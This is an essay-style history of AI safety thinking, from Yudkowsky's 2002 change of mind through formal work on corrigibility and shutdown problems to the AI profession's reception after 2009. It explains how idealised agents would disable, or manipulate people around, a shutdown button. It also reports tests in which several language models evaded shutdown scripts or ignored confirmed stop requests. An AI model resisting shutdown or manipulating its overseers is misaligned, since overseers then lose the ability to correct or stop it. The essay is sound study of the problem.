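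Yudkowsky did not yet think he had been wrong. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The plan made it easier for him to doubt his old view, since he could admit a 10% chance of error, and then 20%, without abandoning the project. But it also meant that he never had to admit a large mistake all at once, so he did not re-examine the strategy he had built on that view. He still wanted to start coding as soon as there was money, and he still thought scientific secrecy was for villains. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language to help with building a superhuman AI.

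### A plot device and a stop

By 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because natural selection is blind and human intelligence can look ahead. When he put a draft online, a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether his ideas about AI were too closely modelled on people. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would be too difficult for human engineers to build.

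He says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he never finished changed this. The story involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to happen, along with whatever leads to that outcome, and so on back in time. The effect has no mind and did not evolve, but like intelligence and natural selection, it pushes the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimization process.

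Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him, though his idea may look like the familiar view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. The word suggests a person who wants something, and who can think again or realise that it isn't what her employers meant. It makes no sense to expect this of a physical effect that simply makes one outcome happen.

He now pictured an AI in the same way. The machine has a model of the world that predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a function that scores the outcomes. It takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. With a different function, the same machine would pursue a different outcome, and it never checks whether that outcome is worth pursuing. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named ten years later.

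Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design, to the extent that it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He does not explain in detail why, but his old argument suggests a reason. A machine that knows only that some unknown goal has value can pursue only instrumental goals, and if it never finds out what the unknown goal is, it never stops collecting computers and energy.

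In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had predicted that if a superintelligence became certain that all goals have zero value, its goal system would collapse and it would go quiet. His comment on this result was "Who cares?" His prediction made a case where nothing has value harmless as well as irrelevant, whereas the later prediction was that the superintelligence would kill everybody.

Yudkowsky reached his conclusion about one imaginary machine by comparing it with another, not by running an experiment. Nobody had built the 1997 design, and he was not about to run any code. The closest he came to an experiment that year was a pair of role-playing sessions, in March and July 2002, in which he played an AI locked in a box and persuaded the person guarding it to let him out. The sessions are relevant to Vinge's point that a prisoner can escape by talking to its captors, but they did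 not test what an AI would want, and he does not credit them with changing his mind.

The conclusion was a sound criticism of his own design, which gave the AI no reason to spare anyone, but it is weaker as a claim about AI in general because real systems may not maximise a single score.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the realisation to late 2002 and says that he decided to stop. He had to say "I'm not ready" and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. He says this was difficult because people who wanted to build human-level AI gave credit for writing code, or for being about to write some, and did not respect somebody who was still working out what the problem was. His new rule was not to proceed until he positively knew that it was safe. He had previously argued for accepting some risk of a fundamental mistake rather than letting others build AI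 first. Now he thought that being the most careful of several reckless projects would not save anybody.

### The memoir and the records

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warns readers not to trust his memory. He says he cannot stand to read his old writing, people who were there have already corrected him once, and he is not sure of the order or year of the important events.

Yudkowsky remembered his old beliefs accurately. His step-by-step argument from 1998 supports his account, as does a message from February 1997, in which Yudkowsky (1997) says that an objective goal would require solving both the origin of existence and the problem of consciousness. In 2008 he recalled linking these same two problems to morality. The old texts also contain the flaws he describes. In the 1998 post, he states the assumption that morality has objective answers, but he doesn't argue that a superintelligence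 would obey them. He only remarks that he couldn't see anything else for it to do.

He had also admitted the mistake long before the memoir. In a mailing-list reply from December 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) mentions in passing that he had once been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He writes that when he was a child, his parents and other people kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of human beings, and still thought so in 2004, but arguing against it led him to the opposite mistake about machines. He had therefore heard a crude form of the orthogonality thesis for years, but accepted the idea only after working it out for himself.

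The records fit less well with what he says he *did*. In the memoir, the only change of strategy he claims for 2001 is giving up his plan for an open-source AI project, which he mentions as an effect of taking the danger seriously. Yudkowsky gave another reason in a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after July 2000. He had come to think that a small private team could build the AI with fewer resources than he had expected. He did not mention safety in the note.

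He also says he believed until 2001 that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the September 1998 post in which he accepted that AI might kill the entire human race. The two accounts agree only if "dangerous" means dangerous to the Singularity, which would fit his remark elsewhere in the memoir that he had thought of the future as indestructible.

*Creating Friendly AI* raises a similar difficulty for the story about 2002. In a scenario Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, an AI asked to settle a mathematical question turns the solar system, including its people, into computing hardware. He says in the memoir that in 2001 he did not know whether a superintelligence could behave like this, though he could evidently already describe it. In 2002 he seems to have become confident that one could, and to have realised that his own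 design was of the same kind.

The institute's early paperwork is ambiguous about whether safety was part of the plan from the beginning. Timelines gives its official purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But the wording comes from an annual tax form, which charities file after the year it covers, so it may reflect what the founders thought in 2001. By April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Later writers disagree about when the institute changed course.

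There is some evidence of the stop in late 2002. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and on his website Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which matches the memoir's date for the break. However, on 9 December 2002 he still wrote that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, "goes on ticking". In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. He may have kept preparing for others to write code after he no longer intended to write it himself.

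He did go on to do safety research, and in 2004 he published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It proposed that a Friendly AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be, and only where those wishes agree. Like the argument of 1997 and Good's suggestion of 1982, this leaves a hard question about ethics for the machine to answer, but the answer now depends on facts about human beings. Yudkowsky also warned that choosing the aim was less urgent than working out how an AI could keep any aim intact while rewriting itself. The paper uses the vocabulary of the science-fiction plot, and he wrote that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence".

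The case is strong but not perfect by the three tests for whether a finding changed someone's mind. The finding came before the change, if Yudkowsky's uncertain chronology is right. He acted differently afterwards, though the shift was less abrupt than he remembers. The written admission came two years late, and the story of the plot device depends on the memoir.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI because of two thoughts, one about a donor and the other about a device in a story. Growing AI capability explains almost none of the change. When he was most enthusiastic, he expected superintelligence within about ten years, and that only made him hurry. AI made no leap in 2002 that could have frightened him.

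*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. If so, he may have moved from one overconfident view to another when he changed his mind about AI. The 1997 argument is flawed whatever his temperament, but neither its flaws nor the orthogonality thesis shows how likely a lethal machine is. His later pessimism about the institute's formal research has to be justified separately.

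### People who heard the arguments and kept building

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that people should first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. People would then build this ability into more powerful machines, which would treat human happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, if those satisfied the recogniser more efficiently than happy people did.

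Hibbard replied that a machine more perceptive than any human would not mistake a microscopic picture of a smile for a person. He was right, but this does not answer the objection, because a machine can know that the picture is not a person and still prefer it if its training taught it to value such pictures.

Hibbard later revised the design. In a 2012 paper on what he called model-based utility functions, the machine first infers a model of the world from its observations and then scores the world as the model describes it. This gives it less reason to tamper with what its own sensors show. He presented the change as a response to other researchers' recent theoretical work on machines that delude themselves, so it is unclear how much Yudkowsky's criticism contributed. Hibbard responded to the discouraging findings by improving his proposal rather than abandoning it.

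Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, responded in the comments under Yudkowsky's post of September 2008. He took the danger seriously but thought the institute's plan for dealing with it was bad. He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for a general AI would probably miss something important, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought the institute was unlikely to finish first or have much effect on the future, because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg expected somebody to switch on a superintelligence, and he preferred one that would *probably* kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He summed up his position as maximising the safety of the first powerful AI.

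Yudkowsky answered that engineers can't add safety to a finished machine as a separate module. In his view, the requirement to be Friendly rules out most designs from the start, so a team that ignores it will be working on the wrong ones. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

Legg and Yudkowsky each had a point, and they were partly answering different questions. If most designs for powerful AI cannot be made safe afterwards, Legg's approach wins the race with a machine that nobody should want. But Yudkowsky's refusal to build such a machine would not protect anyone if other teams were going to build one anyway. Legg was right that the institute would not be first, but its work could still have an effect, because a company can use safety research done by others. Another reader made this point in the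 same thread two years later. Legg's argument about the race is similar to one Yudkowsky had made about nanotechnology in 1999, and Yudkowsky admitted that he used to argue this way.

Ben Goertzel, another researcher trying to build a general AI, was less worried. In the same thread he objected to Yudkowsky's complaint that the field had no place for people who were still trying to understand the problem. He replied that this work was commonly called "theoretical AI research" and that a fair share of academics did it. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he wrote that he had found no convincing argument that an advanced AI would probably destroy humanity unless somebody had proved it safe. He expected people to learn how to make such machines ethical by building early ones and studying how they behaved, which is a version of the repair belief.

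Goertzel held these views while he was part of the institute, which made him its director of research in 2007. In 2008 a grant from the institute helped found OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. Eleven interns worked on the code that summer, just before Yudkowsky published his account of why he had stopped. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the executive director left and the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

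## The search for an AI that accepts correction, 2008 to 2026

From 2008, researchers tried to work out mathematically when a machine would let people switch it off. Most of what they proved about standard designs was discouraging. Some used each failure to guide the next design, while the leaders of the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, eventually lost hope that technical research would succeed in time.

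### A chess robot that protects itself

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. Bostrom made a similar case about instrumental goals four years later. Omohundro's example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot built to play chess. It would resist being turned off, gather resources no matter whom it hurt, and protect its goal from change so that it could play more chess.

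Omohundro used a second argument to extend this to AI of every design. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting petrol. He expected a self-improving machine to remove such inconsistencies from itself. He cited a theorem from economics that an agent nobody can exploit must behave as if it maximises expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He allowed some odd exceptions, such as a machine that deletes part of its goals to save memory, or one that adds revenge to its goals to deter attackers.

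*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) recounts how audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others accused Omohundro of treating machines as people. That accusation is weak, because his argument doesn't require the robot to feel anything. The objection about economics is stronger than he allowed. An agent can avoid driving in circles without ranking every pair of outcomes, so it need not maximise a single score.

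In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the different objection that an agent may not do what would help it reach a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Omohundro's robot has only one goal, so the argument works for the robot. For a machine with many goals, the conclusion depends on how much weight it gives each one. Thorstad's evidence that current systems have suitable scruples is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but not how it would act if it had the job.

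Omohundro stayed fairly hopeful. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that it was extremely hard to give machines suitable goals, but he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

### The price of a shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were somehow indifferent to the explosion.

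*Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, treated the idea more fully. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted a utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, that would make the agent meet five requirements. The agent should shut down if the programmers press the button. If they don't press it, the agent should do its job. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and any machines it builds should obey the button too.

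Suppose that an agent gets 10 units of utility from finishing its job, that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and that interfering with the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The designers have to decide how much utility the agent gets from being shut down.

| Value of shutdown | Leaving the button alone | Best way of interfering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | Disable it: 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
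| 14 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12 | Cause the press: 14 − 0.1 = 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | Either way: 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |

At 4 the agent disables the button, and at 14 it gets itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that the second fault could also be dangerous, because an agent unable to reach its own button might do something terrible to make people press it.

While the job is worth 10, giving shutdown a value of 10 removes the agent's reason to disable the button, but it can give the agent a reason to have the button pressed. Suppose the agent can also take a gamble that is worth 20 or 0 at even odds. The gamble averages 10, the same as the job. But if the agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever it loses, it gets 20 after a win and 10 after a loss, which averages 15. The fixed value also fails when the job's value changes. If the job becomes worth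 30, leaving the button alone gives 20 and disabling it gives 29.9.

Utility indifference, the proposal that Soares and colleagues examined most closely, replaces the fixed value with one that adjusts. For each action *a* that the agent might take first, the designers add a correction to the score for shutdown:

correction(*a*) = E[job score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*]

E is the expected value. When the agent is shut down, the correction gives it exactly the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. If the job is worth 30, a press is also worth 30, so the agent gets 30 by leaving the button alone and 29.9 by disabling it. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any value, however little, merely to change the probability of a press. It will also shut down when the programmers tell it to.

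But with the correction in place, the value of every first action *a* is E[job score | no press, *a*], so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will make no effort to ensure that the machinery obeys the shutdown command. The proposal therefore fails the requirement about the machines the agent builds.

The agent's incentive to gamble also grows if a loss always leads to a press, because the only case without a press is then a win, and the agent values the gamble at 20 instead of 15. It would value a one-in-a-million chance of 20 just as highly, whereas an agent with a fixed shutdown value of 10 would gain almost nothing from such a bet. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. By building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails, the agent raises the expected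 value from 5 to 10, though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

They rejected two other remedies. The first was to penalise deception, but an agent that still has something to gain from deceiving people would look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, but an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

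*Corrigibility* (2015) reported negative results but did not prove the problem insoluble. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation, describes these results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, so they are hard to dispute for agents that do this. Soares and colleagues thought there might be no simple combination of a job score and a shutdown score that would work, and suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether. Even so, they called the field "wide open, ripe for study". They also wrote that failing to make an agent corrigible seemed a sufficient reason to give up on a project.

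### Changing the assumptions

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) returned to the idea of uncertainty. In the paper, a robot tries to maximise what a human values but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which kind of plan it is and stops only the bad ones, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot has a reason to keep its off switch, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

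This depends on the human being a reasonably good judge. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot prefers to act at once when she errs more than 40% of the time. If the robot is certain its plan is good, any chance that she will err is a reason to bypass her. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

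"The Off-Switch Game" concluded that uncertainty about goals is a promising basis for safe design, but that too much of it makes the robot useless. It also noted that the off switch was the robot's only source of information in the model. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. The game shows that deference can be rational, but not how to make it last. It also leaves the drugging example unanswered, because an agent with a mistaken method of learning what people want can become confidently wrong.

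Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, responded to the 2015 paper by proving a broader negative result and then looking for an assumption to drop. He published the theorem in 2024, and Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It concerns agents that have consistent preferences, plan ahead, and do not care, for its own sake, whether they have interfered with the shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to get after one.

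The theorem does not apply when the agent has no preference either way, and Thornley's proposal uses this exception. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, it would prefer one hour with ten coins to one hour with five, but it would have no preference between one hour with ten coins and two hours with any number of coins.

Having no preference between being shut down and finishing a job is different from valuing them equally. An agent that values both at exactly 10 gains a reason to resist shutdown if the job's value rises to 11. An agent with no preference between them would still have none after the same increase. Its preferences are incomplete, but this need not make it easy to exploit. It can avoid giving up something good through a series of harmless-looking trades by refusing any option it ranks below one it has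 already turned down.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same game length, so the agent learns to choose lengths at random and to collect as many coins as it can at each length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible results at both.

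He objects that this makes them less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 by choosing the long game, while an agent that chooses at random collects 50.5 on average. This loss would matter a great deal for an AI that had to decide for itself how long a task should take. But Thornley wants to remove this willingness to live longer for more coins, so some loss is unavoidable, and its size will depend on how often people need the AI to make that choice. Choosing lengths at random in a game also falls short of refusing to spend any effort on avoiding shutdown, which is what safety requires.

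Two papers from 2025 drop other standard assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of environments. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards ahead of the one for doing the job. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game between a human and an AI that can block the shutdown, cause it or defer to the human. "Non-Archimedean" utilities also set strict priorities, because no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. Strict priorities have a known danger, since an agent determined to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might, as Soares and colleagues had warned, waste valuable resources repeatedly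 checking that it could still shut down.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. An AI that escaped human control and reached its own off switch would press it. The proposal amounts to choosing 14 on purpose in the example above, with the risk that the AI manipulates people into shutting it down. The paper defends the proposal by arguing that this risk is not so serious.

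### What the proofs leave open for trained networks

All these results concern agents with known preferences. Developers of current AI systems train a neural network and then try to find out what it does. They choose the score used in training, but the network may not end up with that score as its goal, or with any single goal.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bridge this gap in 2023. They considered an agent in a situation that its training had not covered, where it could either shut down or continue. If every goal consistent with its training is equally likely, and the agent cares enough about the distant future, it will probably continue. Thorstad replies that the goals are not equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that networks learn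 to accept shutdown. Whether they do depends on what they learn from their training, which experiments can investigate.

Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is a warning. An agent that cares about people should conclude from it that continuing might be harmful, even if it would otherwise prefer to carry on. But the argument helps least if the AI doesn't care about people in the right way, which is one of the cases designers want a shutdown button for. Thorstad notes that his dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me," and he thinks an AI with imperfect values would likewise be far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

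Tests suggest that real models are neither relentless maximisers nor reliably obedient. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models working through maths problems that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When a prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore probably caused some of the original behaviour.

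In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to remove another ambiguity: whether the request was genuine. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI systems doing programming work, and gave the models a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, seven recent models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of responses on the three sets of tasks. The highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

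Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still continued, often giving finishing or submitting their work as the reason. One treated a budget warning, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry. This is rather like Omohundro's chess robot, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, the rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Without that check, models could also stop when they should have continued. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 26 of 32 cases where the researchers had planted an unauthorised request in a file or query result it read.

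A machine whose only goal was to finish its task would refuse far more often than these models did, at least when refusing helped. But ignoring a message is much easier than disabling a button or deceiving an operator. The tests gave the models no serious opportunity to do either, so they do not show what a more capable network would do if it could.

### From failed research to pessimism

In December 2020, years after *Corrigibility*, the institute announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This programme was separate from the work on shutdown buttons. The institute had kept most of the programme's research private, so outsiders could not judge whether the problem or the approach was at fault.

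In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which argued that humanity was on course to be killed by AI. He had given up building AI two decades earlier because he did not know how to make it safe. In one item on the list, he wrote that the institute had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. He added that some reasons to resist correction might occur only to very intelligent systems, so good behaviour in weaker ones would offer little reassurance.

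In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and called for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book relies less on theorems about utility than on the fact that developers cannot choose or inspect the goals that AI systems acquire in training.

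By all three tests, the institute's failures helped to change its leaders' minds: the failures came first, the leaders cited them in writing, and the institute changed its work. The leaders gave up the belief that their research would produce a solution in time. They had long since stopped assuming that advanced AI would go well. Growing AI capability also contributed, because they judged the problem too hard to solve before somebody built a superintelligence. A researcher who expected superintelligence to take two centuries could have met the same failures and kept working. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably contain simple methods that work.

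The failures are much better evidence about the institute's methods than about the problem. A small group had worked on the problem for a few years, mostly with idealised agents, and Soares and colleagues had predicted in 2015 that the eventual framework would look nothing like theirs. The later proposals for incomplete preferences and ranked rewards partly support this prediction, because they avoid the 2015 results by dropping the assumption of one overall score. None is yet a method for training a powerful AI that reliably accepts correction.

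Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a more direct reply in 2022. He agreed with much of "AGI Ruin", including that the danger was serious, but objected that Yudkowsky conflated two claims. People may have only one chance to align the first AI that could overpower them, but it doesn't follow that they can learn nothing beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. Christiano also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. This is the strongest reply, because it would hold even if the institute's theoretical work had been as good as possible. Yudkowsky's answer is that the lessons may stop applying once a machine is capable enough to overpower people, and no test of a weaker machine can entirely rule that out.

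## The AI profession and a sceptical funder, 2009 to 2016

In February 2009, some of the best-known researchers in AI met at Asilomar in California. Among other things, they discussed whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and most doubted it. Six years later, several of them signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and some won grants to do that research. The views of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, changed more. In 2012 he argued that the Singularity Institute's work, if it had any effect on the danger from AI, would increase it. By 2016 he had made reducing that danger a major priority for the money he helped to give away.

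### The Asilomar panel

The researchers belonged to a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had set up in 2008. AAAI lists 25 members, including the co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's brief mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity and included responding to worries about losing control, so the members had at least come across the main arguments.

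Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why researchers felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman never give the reasons for that comfort. The closest they come is to say that AI had progressed gradually, and that AI scientists openly called its progress somewhat disappointing. They contrast this with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which biologists held because they had just learned to alter genetic material and urgently needed to decide what to do about it.

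In a reply printed with *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), the AI researcher Itamar Arel attributed the panel's attitude to this frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and wrote that dismissing the possibility of human-level machines might prove a historic mistake. The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, who chaired its subgroup on control, told a correspondent that many people had supported the reassuring wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen.

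The panel did recommend research into better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" to help people study how likely one was. Other proposals covered machines that explain their reasoning, privacy, legal liability, and defences against malicious software that learns about its victims. Much of this would count as AI safety research today. The panel members thought that ordinary research would deal with the problems and that the worst ones were unlikely, but they did not think that AI would go well whatever anyone did.

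### Machines that began to see

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a January 2015 talk, Selman described a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. About five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and decision-making that relied on something else to tell the machine what was around it, but nothing could do this well. Selman said that even Stanley, the robot car that Sebastian Thrun's team built for a desert race in 2005, drove around "blind". Once computers could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect the older methods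 to the real world, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

This was an advance in what AI could do. Selman mentions no failed safety proposal or misbehaving machine in his slides. Better perception is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but not to expect it to be dangerous.

The success may also have made researchers less confident in their own forecasts. Selman noted that the core ideas behind the new neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more data and computing power, and that many researchers had abandoned them. The profession had failed to predict its own biggest advance. If researchers were comfortable in 2009 because they thought AI moved slowly, that failure gave them reason to be less sure of that.

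Selman is a good witness because he co-chaired the panel and wrote the slides while the change was happening. But he gave no figures, and he could only judge the mood of people he knew. He also reported that researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching had not agreed on what to do.

### *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell

In 2014, between the panel and Selman's talk, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue goals that harm them. Much of what we know about how AI researchers received it comes from Karnofsky's recollections in Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made the same arguments as the Singularity Institute, only more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable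 attention, and friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues.

Karnofsky was particularly struck that Stuart Russell agreed there was a "value alignment problem". Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. In a comment on the website Edge in November 2014, he warned that a machine's goals might not match human values, and he made the same argument about instrumental goals as Omohundro. Both points, unlike better perception, are reasons to think something would go wrong. By 2012 Russell's textbook already had three and a half pages on the risks of AI and on Friendly AI, so he was not a sudden convert.

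### Puerto Rico, the letter and the money

The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014, brought the two camps together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers included Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, and the institute kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. Selman spoke in a session on the intelligence explosion alongside Bostrom and Elon Musk, although a panel he had co-chaired six years earlier had thought warnings like theirs overdone. Vinge, Legg and Yudkowsky were on the session's discussion panel.

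An open letter followed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reported more than 70 signatories by 11 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The early signatories included eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel.

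The letter is milder than this history suggests. It cites progress in AI as the reason to act now, mentions "potential pitfalls" without describing any catastrophe, and names the 2009 panel as a forerunner. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which almost nobody would oppose. Yann LeCun signed it, though he expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement. Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, signed too, and Selman used one of Etzioni's examples to show how much machines still could not do. When told that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", people know at once that "it" means the table, but computers of the time struggled to work this out. A signature therefore shows that someone thought safety research worthwhile, but not that they feared losing control of AI.

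The letter did bring in money. On 15 January the Cambridge centre announced that Musk had given $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk had already voiced concern about AI, so the letter probably affected his willingness to fund research more than his opinion of the danger.

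Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and the Future of Life Institute chose 37, which shared about $7 million over up to three years. The largest grant was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won a grant for work on aligning superintelligent systems. Members of the 2009 panel also won grants, including Manuela Veloso, who proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, who wanted systems to notice when they were in a situation their designers had not foreseen.

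Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) notes that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the projects, although it was largely responsible for the progress that had made researchers take notice. Open Philanthropy suspected that some strong teams had withdrawn because the grants were small relative to the effort of applying. Dario Amodei, who helped it review the applications, later co-wrote the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt directly with machine learning.

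### Those who were not persuaded

Andrew Ng sat on the 2009 panel and was a leading figure in deep learning, so he knew as well as anyone how fast machine perception had improved. The magazine's printed list of early signatories does not include him. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem so distant that he saw no useful way to work on it.

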